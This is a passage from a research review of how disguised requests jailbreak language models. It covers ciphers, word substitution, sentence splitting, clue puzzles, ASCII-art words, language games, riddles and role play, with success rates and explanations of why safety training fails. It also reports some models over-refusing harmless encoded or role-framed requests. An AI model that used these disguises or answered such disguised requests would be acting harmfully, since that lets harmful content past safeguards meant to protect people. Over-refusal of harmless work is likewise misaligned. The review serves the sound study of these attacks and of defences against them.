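Before using the program, the researchers tried every cipher once on each of 520 harmful requests, with 12 models current in May 2025. Most individual ciphers succeeded less than 70% of the time, but different ciphers succeeded on different requests, and no pattern held for all the models. For each of the eight models without a reasoning stage, at least one cipher worked on more than 93% of the requests.

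Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly resisted the ciphers better. The ciphers worked much less often on three of the four than on the other models, and DeepSeek's R1 was the exception. Even on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four, at least one of the 21 ciphers worked for 45% of the requests. Chen and colleagues think that a reasoning model first decodes the request in its intermediate steps and can then recognise it as harmful.

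They then ran the program on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each. They chose the models that had resisted best in three groups, and gave a selection of the older ciphers from Handa and colleagues the same number of attempts:

| Model | *MetaCipher*, first attempt | *MetaCipher*, ten attempts | Older custom ciphers, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 10B | 62% | 88% | 42% |
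| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 68% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 60% | 3% |

The ciphers of 2024 had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps partly because they encode the whole request, which makes it harder to read. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ciphers, because the *MetaCipher* prompts also contained other devices. When Chen and colleagues removed one of these, the ten-attempt rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60% to 13%, while the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose slightly, from 68% to 72%.

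The learning made a modest difference. On HarmBench, the full program succeeded on 83.0% of requests to Falcon3 10B, while a version that picked untried ciphers at random succeeded on 72.2%. For another open model, InternLM 2.5, the rates were 77.8% and 71.0%. Most of the success came from having many ciphers and trying repeatedly, which suggests that defending against any one cipher would achieve little.

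### The limits of a list of known codes

A filter that decodes public codes works only on those on its list. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested such a filter in an experiment on data leaks rather than refusals. An assistant built on GPT-4o held a secret string, and the attack tried to make it output the string in disguised form. With no filter, the string leaked in 56.7% of trials. A filter that searched for the exact string reduced this only to 50.0%, because it missed reversed and encoded versions.

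A better filter removed spaces and hyphens and undid reversal, Base64 and hexadecimal, which writes characters as numbers in base 16. It stopped every leak in the forms it could decode. It did not decode ROT13, and the string leaked in every ROT13 trial. In a separate check, GPT-4o correctly wrote five of the six codes requested but failed all ten times with the sixth, Base32. The model's abilities therefore limit which codes can carry a leak, but still allow many.

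ROT13 is easy to add to such a list, and so are the other shifts of the alphabet, since there are only 25 in all. Random alphabets are another matter. There are 26 choices for the first letter, 25 for the second and so on, which gives

26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶

possible alphabets. A filter that tried a billion of them every second would need about 13 billion years to get through them all. If each letter stands for a different two-digit number from 10 to 99, there are more than 10⁴⁹ possibilities. Safety training faces the same difficulty, since no set of examples can include more than a tiny fraction of these codes. A model or guard would have to learn to recognise a harmful meaning in whatever code it arrives.

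The model needs the key to decode a message, so the conversation must contain the mapping or enough examples to work it out, unless someone has already trained the model on the code. A guard that reads the whole conversation therefore has the same information as the model it protects and does not have to search through every possible alphabet. A guard that checks each message separately may receive only the scrambled text.

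Ordinary codebreaking can also help. A cipher that always replaces a given letter with the same symbol preserves the patterns of the language, so the most common symbol in a long English message probably stands for "e". This method needs a fair amount of text, which a one-line request may not provide.

### Newer models

Codes remained common in jailbreaks in 2026. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. Zhu and colleagues put multiple-choice science questions into these jailbreaks and checked how many the models answered correctly. This part of the study measured how well the models could answer disguised questions, not whether they would refuse a harmful request.

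The stronger Claude models handled ciphers better. In transcripts from three Claude models, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79), and Opus 4.5 read several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. The difference between weak and strong models was more gradual for complex ciphers than for role play and similar methods, which caused Haiku 4.5 trouble but only slightly reduced the larger models' accuracy.

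In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) found that some recent frontier models could learn an unfamiliar letter code from the prompt, while older and smaller ones produced gibberish. Rivasseau proposed mandatory reasoning as a remedy for these attacks.

An unfamiliar code can also make a model refuse more often. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that Mistral refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% of encoded ones. Heavy safety training probably doesn't explain the increase, because Mistral did not reliably refuse harmful requests in plain text.

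## Word substitution, puzzles and role games

A message written entirely in cipher looks odd, and the model has to decode all of it. Other methods hide only the words most likely to cause a refusal. If a developer had forbidden questions about bread, a user could disguise only "bread" in "How do I bake bread for a family of four?" and leave the rest in plain English. Researchers have replaced such words with other words, riddles and drawings.

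A model can decode one hidden word more easily than a fully encoded message, because the rest of the sentence narrows down what the word could be. In "How do I bake ___?", the context rules out nearly every noun in English. Mistakes also do less damage. Peng, Long and colleagues (2024) note in *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking* that a few wrong characters can make a Base64 answer unreadable, whereas a misspelled English answer usually still makes sense. A guard model can also read the plain part of the sentence, but it has to work out the hidden word before it can tell whether the question is harmful.

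The attacker first has to find the words that reveal a request as harmful. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ArtPrompt*, blank out one word at a time and skip words such as "a" and "the". Other methods leave the choice to a language model. In an early example, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive phrases in each request and disguised only those. The method succeeded on 34% of their 32 requests to GPT-4 and 59% of those to Claude v1.3. It did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had trouble following complex prompts.

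### Replacing words

In the simplest form of word substitution, the user supplies a list of substitutes along with the altered sentence. This was the only cipher Handa and colleagues tested that all four of their models read well. Even Llama 3.1 8B decoded 90% of these requests, though it could not fully decode any in Base64.

The success rates, like those for the other ciphers in the study, include the effect of the sentence that nudged the model towards answering. The last column below is the difference between the first two.

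| Model | Nudge alone, in plain English | Word substitution | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% | 40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 66% | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 54% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 88% | 22 |

Each model received 50 requests, so the difference for Llama 3.1 70B is only three requests. The disguise clearly mattered for GPT-4o. It decoded 98% of the requests with substituted words, about as many as in Base64, but the Base64 jailbreaks succeeded far less often. Its safety training therefore seems to have carried over better to Base64 than to word substitution.

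Handa and colleagues also tried encoding either the altered sentence or the list of substitutes in ROT13. GPT-4o recovered 80% of the requests when the sentence was encoded, but only 54% when the list was. They suggest that the model can use the rest of a sentence to correct a badly decoded word, while list entries lack that context.

Word substitution can spoil a model's answer by leading it to mix the substitute's ordinary meaning with its assigned one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found such replies when they compared several of these methods in *WordGame*. In one case, "banana" stood for another object, and the model explained that this object had a peel and a stem. The GPT-4 judge counted the reply as a successful jailbreak, which Zhang and colleagues regard as an error.

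Replacing words with synonyms does not require a list that explains the substitutions. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes a program that swaps single words for synonyms and checks the model's internal representation of the prompt after each change, looking for versions that resemble harmless prompts. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually give to users of their chat systems. The finished prompt is ordinary English, so a filter that looks for codes would find nothing.

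One cipher that Chen and colleagues collected hides words in a paragraph and gives their positions, as in a book cipher. As with the word puzzles in *PUZZLED*, a model must find or infer the missing words before it can judge the request.

### Splitting the sentence

In some requests, no single word reveals what is being asked. A model that refuses to discuss baking bread might accept "bake" and "bread" separately. *DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) exploits this by splitting a request into phrases. GPT-4 first parses the sentence, then a program groups neighbouring words into phrases labelled as instructions, verbs, nouns or connecting structure.

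Li and colleagues then get the target model to reassemble the phrases by showing it a harmless sentence of the same form, already assembled and answered. For a question about bread, the harmless sentence might be about growing tomatoes. The model then treats the phrases of the real request in the same way. Li and colleagues do not ask for the reassembly directly because a model that reassembled the request openly would probably refuse it.

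The noun that reveals the harmful request stays in the prompt unless a further step replaces it with a synonym, so a filter that looked for the word could still catch many of these prompts. Li and colleagues found that splitting the request into phrases contributed most of the effect and the synonyms contributed less. They also measured the probability of the opening words of a refusal in two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. It was much lower for the separated phrases than for the original sentence, although the words were the same, which suggests that the models were responding partly to how the words combined.

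People and a GPT judge disagreed about how often the method worked:

| Target model | Success, GPT judge | Success, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude 2 | 27% | 26% |
| Vicuna 7B | 82% | 98% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62% | 44% |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to the effect on the GPT judge of disclaimers that some models add after a harmful answer. A disclaimer could cause the judge to miss a success, as may have happened with GPT-4 and Vicuna, but it is less clear how one would cause the judge to count too many successes with Llama 2.

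### Working from clues

A puzzle can hide a single word, as a riddle about bread does, or use a set of clues to hide the whole purpose of a request. For example, the clues might describe someone who buys flour, leaves a bowl in a warm place for an hour and then heats the oven. None of these clues is a question about bread, but together they leave little doubt that the person is making it.

*Play Guessing Game with LLM* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Puzzler, a system built on this principle. Language models generate clues that each reveal only part of the aim. The target model never receives the original request. It reads the clues in a fictional scene, works out what the character intends and writes out the plan.

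Chang and colleagues tested the system on 150 requests from two collections. Three of the researchers read each reply and counted it as a success only if they all agreed that it contained something harmful, immoral or illegal. The average success rate was 96.6% for four closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro) and 17.0% for two versions of Llama 2.

Because a model can guess the wrong purpose from a set of clues, the researchers also checked whether each harmful reply matched the original request. On one of the two collections, every reply from GPT-4 counted as a success, but only 88% of them followed the request. For Gemini Pro, 92% of replies were harmful and 89% of those followed the request, so about 82% of attempts produced a harmful answer to the original request. These lower figures better fit Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires the answer to be on topic.

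Chang and colleagues observed that the Llama models reacted strongly to wording from published jailbreaks and often refused even harmless questions placed inside it. Puzzler borrows its fictional scene from such a jailbreak, so the low rate for Llama 2 does not show that it inferred the harmful request from the clues. Llama 2 7B also answered only 20% of questions about how to *prevent* the harmful acts, which suggests that it refused based on the subject of a question rather than its intent.

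### Words drawn in symbols

In ASCII art, the word "tea" might look like this:

```
#####  #####   ###
  #    #      #   #
  #    ####   #####
  #    #      #   #
  #    #####  #   #
```

A person sees the letters at once, but a language model receives a single sequence of symbols in which the T's upright stroke is spread over several lines, with parts of the E and the A in between.

Jiang and colleagues first tested whether models could read such drawings. They drew 36 letters and digits in 234 fonts, which gave 8,424 pictures of single characters. GPT-4 scored highest, identifying about 25% of them. Random guessing would have identified about 3%, and the smallest Llama 2 model identified 1%. On strings of two to four characters, GPT-4's best score was 3%. Adding solved examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

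A model that can't read the drawing may still be vulnerable. ArtPrompt draws only the words that would reveal the request as harmful, and Jiang and colleagues argue that the model can often infer them from the rest of the sentence. Results from Handa and colleagues are consistent with that. GPT-4o fully decoded none of the ArtPrompt requests, but the judge still counted 16% of its replies as harmful. Gemini 1.5 Flash fully decoded 2%, and the judge counted 26% of its replies as harmful. In such cases the drawing works mainly as a blank for the model to fill. The model may guess the wrong words, so a harmful reply doesn't always answer the hidden request.

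Zhang and colleagues allowed up to five attempts at each request and found that ArtPrompt succeeded on 37% of requests to GPT-4 and 12% of those to Claude 3. A later method, *ArtPerception* (2025), adds a preliminary test of how well a model recognises drawn text. The disguise could become more effective as models get better at reading these pictures, because they will depend less on guessing. A safeguard that reads the pictures equally well would also depend less on guessing.

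### Spoken language games

Children have long used spoken codes to keep secrets from adults. Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "bread" becomes "eadbray". Ubbi Dubbi puts "ub" before each vowel sound, so "How do I bake bread?" becomes "Hubow dubo ubI bubake brubead?" Like a cipher, these games change every word, but a person can learn to understand them by ear.

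Peng and colleagues tested Ubbi Dubbi, the similar games Aigy Paigy and Alfa Balfa, and the written game leetspeak, but not Pig Latin. They encoded 300 harmful questions in each game, asked for answers in the same form, and translated the answers back into ordinary English. GPT-4o mini then labelled each reply as harmful, refused or unclear. Unclear replies were unrelated to the question or dealt only with its harmless part.

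| Target model | Harmful | Unclear | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85–93% | 6–13% | 0–2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60–75% | 24–38% | 1–3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20–83% | 3–6% | 11–77% |

The ranges cover the four games. GPT-4o mini gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o, but it hardly ever refused, so its lower rate came from confusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 77% of the questions in leetspeak but only 11% of those in Aigy Paigy. Leetspeak is much better known online, and Anthropic may have covered it in safety training.

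The researchers also invented eight rules, such as moving the last letter of each word to the front, which turns "bread" into "dbrea". The best of these succeeded on more than 80% of questions to each model. Peng and colleagues conclude that a more advanced model is often less safe, because the established games succeeded most often against GPT-4o. The invented games support this less well, since five of the eight succeeded more often against GPT-4o mini than against GPT-4o.

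It is also uncertain how much of the effect came from the games. The prompts told the model never to decline, and the results include no rate for plain English questions with the same instructions. Wei and colleagues had already found that, without disguising the request, instructions ruling out the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on 25% of requests to GPT-4 and 16% of those to Claude v1.3.

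Peng and colleagues then tried to fix this weakness by training Llama 3.1 70B to refuse harmful questions in one invented game, mixing in general material so that it would stay useful. They repeated this for each of the eight games. Each trained model gave harmful answers to only 0% to 3% of questions in its own game, but to between 23% and 75% of questions in the others.

Each game's success rate was nearly the same whichever other game the model had learned to refuse. The eighth game, for example, succeeded on 68% to 75% of questions in each of the seven models trained on a different game. Learning to refuse one game therefore seems to have had almost no effect on the others.

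Even small changes to a game defeated the training. One game inserted a fixed string between the letters of each word. After training on that game, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of questions. When the researchers changed the string but kept the rule, the rate rose to between 75% and 98%. The original game reached 42% to 51% on models trained on other games, and the paper does not explain why the altered versions had higher rates. The researchers trained each model on only one game, so the experiment does not show whether training on dozens would make models refuse more generally.

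### Riddles and unrelated tasks

Most of the methods above disguise only the question. WordGame, a method from Zhang and colleagues, also changes the form of the answer. They reasoned that safety training rewards refusing a recognisable request over giving a recognisable harmful answer, so they tried to make both the request and the expected answer unfamiliar.

To disguise the question, a language model picks the most revealing word, rewrites the request to use that word only once, and replaces it with a placeholder. It then writes hints to the missing word. For "bread", the hints might be that the word has one syllable, rhymes with "said" and names something people toast. The hints tended to describe a word's sound, spelling and use more than its meaning. Zhang and colleagues report that all the models they tested could solve these riddles accurately, even when some of the hints were wrong.

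The prompt also obfuscates the response by requiring the model to explain its reasoning about each hint before it turns to the request. A compliant reply therefore begins with several lines about syllables and rhymes, unlike a standard refusal or a standard harmful answer. An extended version, WordGame+, places the riddle among unrelated general-knowledge questions, on subjects such as history and philosophy, so that the reply resembles a completed quiz.

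A model can keep using the placeholder in the harmful part of its reply. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3 used it throughout its instructions instead of the hidden word, so a filter that searched the instructions for that word would have missed them.

Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed. They used a random 10% of AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and allowed repeated attempts.

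| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the riddle | 98% | 62% | 68% | 38% |
| With reasoning over the hints as well | 100% | 74% | 80% | 46% |
| With unrelated questions as well | 96% | 86% | 78% | 76% |

The riddle made the largest difference for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and GPT-4. The sample had only about 50 requests, so each request accounts for about two points. With Claude 3, the unrelated questions added 30 points, or about fifteen requests, which was nearly as much as the riddle added. The reasoning step added about four requests. On GPT-4, the last step lost one request.

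Zhang and colleagues think the unrelated questions did not help with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the method already worked well on them and the extra complexity made the replies worse. The first reason is plausible, since after the reasoning step GPT-4 had only about ten requests left on which the attack could still gain, compared with 27 for Claude 3. The second is less convincing, because the same questions improved the attack from 74% to 86% on Llama 2, which is usually considered a weaker model than GPT-4.

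The kind of failure may matter more than the number of failures. If Claude 3 could solve the riddles, as the researchers report, then most of its failures with the riddle alone were probably refusals, in which it recovered the request and recognised it as harmful. Changing the form of the answer could overcome some of those refusals. It would not help when a reply failed because it was vague or muddled, and GPT-4's remaining failures may have been largely of this kind. The published rates combine refusals with poor answers, so they cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

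The small loss on GPT-4 may also be chance. Zhang and colleagues ran both versions on the whole of AdvBench, first with up to five attempts at each request and then with up to 25:

| Target model | WordGame, 5 attempts | WordGame+, 5 attempts | WordGame, 25 attempts | WordGame+, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 78% | 96% | 92% |
| Claude 3 | 37% | 83% | 52% | 94% |

For GPT-4, the unrelated questions raised the rate slightly in one test and lowered it slightly in the other. For Claude 3, they raised it by more than 40 points in both tests. A more capable model wrote the riddles in the second test, so the number of attempts is not the only difference between the columns for five and 25 attempts.

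The choice of questions hardly mattered. Across five random sets of questions, the lowest success rate was 74% for GPT-4 and 72% for Claude 3, close to the rates in the step-by-step test. The effect didn't depend on the riddle either. When Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated prompt to two other methods, the success rate on Claude 3 rose from 6% to 68% for word substitution and from 0% to 46% for Puzzler.

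These results show that unrelated tasks can weaken a refusal, but not exactly how. Extra questions change the answer, as intended, but they also make the prompt longer and surround the request with harmless text. The step-by-step test had no version that combined unrelated questions with a plain request, which would have shown what the questions do by themselves. Wei and colleagues had tested something similar in 2023, without any riddle. Prompts that placed a request among unrelated ones succeeded on 44% of their requests to GPT-4 and 47% of those to Claude v1.3.

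WordGame got the model to give instructions for doing something harmful, but could not get it to do the thing itself, a limitation that its success rates don't reflect. In the bread example, it might get the model to explain how to write a poem about bread, but not to write one.

### Playing a part

Role games leave the request readable and ask the model to play a character who has a reason to answer it. Wei and colleagues tested four popular prompts of this kind from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared and rated jailbreaks. The most successful one worked for 75% of 32 requests on GPT-4 and for none on Claude v1.3. On a second set of 317 requests, the rates were 86% and 0%.

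Besides assigning a role, that prompt gave detailed instructions and dictated how the answer should begin, so Wei and colleagues describe it as a combination. The 75% therefore does not measure role play alone. Such prompts rely on what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, where following instructions or continuing a text naturally conflicts with refusing.

Wei and colleagues say that every role-play attack failed on Claude, but their results show that one of the four succeeded on 9% of requests, or three of the 32. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude refused even a harmless question when it came inside one of these prompts, so it seems to have been reacting to the role rather than the request. Prompts without a role, including combinations that used Base64, still worked on the same model.

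The placement of a role can matter as much as its content. One of the four prompts never worked on GPT-4 when the user typed it as a message. It succeeded on 53% of the requests when Wei and colleagues put the role in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. Users of chat websites normally can't edit the system prompt, and Wei and colleagues treat this test as outside their definition of a jailbreak.

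### A cipher expert without a cipher

SelfCipher can separate the effect of a role from that of a code. Yuan and colleagues kept the cipher expert's role and the unsafe examples from their tests of real ciphers, but wrote everything in ordinary language. They still told the model to communicate in "Cipher Code". On English requests about crime, SelfCipher worked on GPT-4 about as often as the Caesar cipher did.

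They then removed or replaced parts of the prompt. The table shows GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies, with a dash where GPT-4 produced hardly any valid replies.

| Contents of the prompt | Plain English (SelfCipher) | Morse | Caesar | ASCII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and unsafe examples | 70.9% | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% |
| Unsafe examples only | 1.0% | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% |
| Role only | 3.0% | – | – | 6.5% |
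| Role and harmless examples | 1.0% | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% |

When the prompts were in plain English, the role and the unsafe examples each had little effect alone, but together they produced unsafe replies to most of the requests. A developer who tested the two separately would have concluded that both were almost harmless.

How much a real cipher contributes depends on what else is in the prompt. When the prompt already included the role and the unsafe examples, a cipher added almost nothing, and Morse code lowered the rate. When the prompt included only the unsafe examples, a cipher raised the rate from 1.0% in plain English to between 52.8% and 60.8%. Either the role or the cipher therefore seems to be enough to make the unsafe examples effective, and using both is little better than using one.

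The bottom row gives the best indication of a cipher's effect when the model has no unsafe examples to imitate. Morse code and the Caesar cipher still weakened GPT-4's refusals, but ASCII made almost no difference compared with plain English.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that language models may have a "secret cipher" of their own, which the role brings out. As evidence, they report that GPT-4, in this role, answered strings of jumbled letters, digits or punctuation with strings in the same style. This shows that the model imitated the look of coded text, but not that the strings had any meaning for it. The SelfCipher requests and answers themselves were in ordinary English.

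The paper also offers a simpler explanation. Safety training takes place mainly in natural language, so telling the model that the conversation is in another kind of language may be enough to weaken the training's effect. When the researchers replaced "Cipher Code" with "English" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. The expert role was therefore not enough on its own, and mentioning a code mattered even though the prompt contained no coded text. Several other terms used in place of "Cipher Code" also led to unsafe answers.

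SelfCipher's effect varied greatly between models. It produced unsafe replies to 38.2% of requests to GPT-3.5, 70% of those to Falcon 180B, a large open model, and 6% of those to Claude 2. Among the Llama 2 models, the rate was 16% for the smallest, 24% for the middle one and zero for the largest. Yuan and colleagues tested the largest through an online demonstration that included a safety prompt, which may have lowered its rate.

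## Why safety training misses disguised requests

When Peng and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful questions in one language game, it still answered them in the others. Researchers disagree about why such failures happen. The model may have seen too few refusals in unusual kinds of text, it may be unable to decode a message and check it for harm at the same time, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. More varied training examples would address the first problem but might do little about the other two.

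### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues call conflicts between these aims "competing objectives". For example, a user can make a harmful request in plain English and tell the model to begin its reply with cheerful agreement. That instruction looks harmless, but a refusal is unlikely to follow such a beginning.

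Wei and colleagues tested this idea by varying the instructions and found that success depended on their content. A prompt that dictated an agreeable opening for the response succeeded on 22% of 32 requests to GPT-4, while one that dictated a simple greeting succeeded on 6%. Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal also worked on some requests, while encouraging that wording never did.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. If this explanation is right, a disguise should fail on a model that cannot read it and work on one that can, until developers add similar examples to safety training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in this way on Base64. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, training on one game nearly eliminated harmful answers in that game, which is also consistent with the explanation.

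The explanation is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders can't see the training data. A successful attack is often the only sign that safety training did not cover a disguise. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" predicts that two problems will persist as models grow. The first is that safety competes with other aims, even during safety training. InstructGPT's training objective, for example, penalised the model for drifting too far from the base model and rewarded it for predicting ordinary text, whatever the model's size. The second is that models can read kinds of text that safety training doesn't cover. Larger models learn to read more kinds, which can widen this gap.

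### What preference tuning compares

Zhang and colleagues, who designed WordGame, looked for the weakness in preference tuning. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

*L* = −E[ log σ( β log( π(*w* | *x*) / π₀(*w* | *x*) ) − β log( π(*l* | *x*) / π₀(*l* | *x*) ) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is a request, *w* the preferred ("winning") answer and *l* the rejected ("losing") one.
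- π(*w* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *w* to request *x*.
- π₀ is the same probability for a fixed copy of the model from before preference tuning.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the model may move away from that copy.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E means the average over all the examples in the dataset.

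In safety training, *x* is usually a harmful request, *w* a refusal and *l* a harmful answer. Each fraction is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since tuning began. At the start both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the difference between the logarithms is log 4, σ(log 4) is 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

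The loss covers only the requests in the dataset and two answers to each. It affects replies to other prompts indirectly, because the same parameters produce every reply. Zhang and colleagues argue that a disguise can weaken this effect by removing the words that harmful requests in the dataset tend to share, and by changing the request to one that neither a standard refusal nor a standard harmful answer would satisfy.

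Suppose a user wants a library's opening hours from the imaginary model that must not reveal them, and hides the question in a quiz about European capitals. Neither a bare refusal nor a bare statement of the hours would answer the quiz, so the model might give the refusal a probability of one in 1,000 and the statement one in 100,000. It then favours the refusal over the statement by 100 to 1, as training intended, but 99.9% of the time it writes something else, which could be a completed quiz that includes the opening hours.

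This would explain why adding unrelated questions to WordGame helped so much against Claude 3. But a refusal can still fit a new prompt, because "I can't help with that" is a possible reply to almost anything, including a quiz, and a model may learn to use it broadly. The argument also applies less well to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own replies during training and receives a score for each. Such training can penalise a harmful quiz answer that isn't in any dataset, provided that the training prompts include such quizzes. OpenAI's training of GPT-4, for example, used classifiers to supply extra reward signals.

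The preference-data argument is best understood as a more detailed form of mismatched generalisation, extending it from unfamiliar questions to unfamiliar answers. The argument can be partly tested on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, another group, Zhang and colleagues, compared the model's refusal rates for harmful requests and harmless requests on matching themes. The table gives the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. A large difference means the model's refusals depend on whether a request is harmful.

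| Latest training stage | Plain text | Homoglyphs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| DPO | 79 | 29 | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80 | 46 | 34 |

DPO improved the model's discrimination by 24 points in plain text but by only 9 in homoglyphs, as expected from the preference-data argument. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, then added 17 points in homoglyphs and almost nothing in plain text. Over these two stages, which followed supervised fine-tuning, discrimination improved about equally in both forms, so it remained lower in homoglyphs. Each rate comes from 100 requests, so the changes at single stages are uncertain. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, so the figures do not measure how often a jailbreak would succeed.

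The same researchers also put unaltered text inside the prompt that describes the text as encoded, to separate the prompt's effect from that of the altered characters. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen2.5 7B's barely changed, from 11% to 12%. Llama seems to have learned to refuse the format of an attack, which is also a failure of generalisation, but one that makes the model too cautious.

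### The overload explanation

Huang and colleagues attribute the success of their random-alphabet attack to computational overload rather than mismatched generalisation. A model conversing in an invented code has to translate the question, compose an answer, translate that answer into the code and judge whether the request is harmful. They suggest that a difficult code takes up so much of the model's limited computation that its judgement of harm suffers.

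The main evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models received the questions in code, after worked examples, and their scores fell steadily as the code became harder. Attacks on the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, however, succeeded most often at middling difficulty. Attacks on Gemini models kept improving as the codes became easier.

The falling MMLU scores show that working in code makes a model less able in general. They do not show that recognising harm draws on the same capacity. Nor does the peak in attack success require overload. An attack succeeds only if the model can decode and answer the request and also fails to refuse it:

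success rate = share it can decode and answer × share of those it does not refuse

The following invented figures produce a peak without any competition for capacity:

| Code | Can decode and answer | Does not refuse | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Middling | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Hard | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

The middle column could rise because decoding leaves the model less capacity for judgement, as Huang and colleagues propose, or because the text looks less and less like the examples in safety training. Replacing more letters makes a code both harder and less familiar, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Neither explanation fits Gemini's results well, unless its safety training was weak even for lightly altered text.

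Comparing disguises that a model decodes equally well helps show why safety training misses them. In tests by Handa and colleagues, GPT-4o decoded nearly all requests in both Base64 and word substitution, but word substitution succeeded as a jailbreak four times as often. A lack of word-substitution examples in safety training would easily explain the difference. Overload from decoding would explain it only if word substitution takes the model more effort than Base64. This is possible, because accuracy doesn't measure effort.

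The model that Peng and colleagues trained is further evidence that overload is not a complete explanation. It refused nearly every harmful question in the game it was trained on, so decoding the game apparently left it enough capacity to refuse. But it might have learned to refuse everything in that game without decoding it.

A cleaner test would be to train a model to read a new code fluently, using only harmless text. As decoding becomes easier, refusals should return if overload causes the failure, but not if a lack of safety examples causes it.

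### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

Studies of a model's internal activity can show whether it registers a disguised request as harmful. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect these for many harmful and harmless requests and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

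They can then score a new request by how far its activations point in that direction. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from the activations of chat models sharply reduced their refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* later found different directions for different kinds of refusal. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, which means a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

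Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used these two directions to compare successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Before the model began its reply, the signals differed by type of attack:

| Attack | Method | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Role play | Active | Suppressed |
| CodeAttack | Disguise as program code | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewording | Suppressed | Active |

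The results for DAN fit the competing-objectives explanation, since the model detected the harm but something else outweighed refusal. With CodeAttack, the model represented the prompts much like harmless ones, as mismatched generalisation would predict. PAIR is harder to explain because it succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, which shows that a high score in the refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal.

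The harmfulness signal returned once the model began to answer. At the token where each type of attack scored highest, DAN and PAIR looked much like ordinary harmful answers, while CodeAttack fell between harmful and harmless. Chua and colleagues think the signal comes too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to answering.

Earlier studies had found part of this pattern. In *JailbreakLens* (2024), probes that could distinguish harmful requests from safe ones classified jailbreak prompts as safe. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also found that jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal, but those that lowered it more were not clearly more successful. One role-play prompt lowered the signal relatively little in a Qwen model and still succeeded about 97% of the time.

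### Where the refusal signal fails

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced the failure to particular layers in three small open models. In ordinary text, a component in a middle layer, which Frank calls a gate, responds to sensitive content and starts the refusal. Components in later layers then strengthen the gate's signal. When Frank taught the models a letter-substitution cipher through examples in the prompt, the signal that the gate normally picks up fell by 66% in Qwen3 8B, 70% in Gemma 2 2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini.

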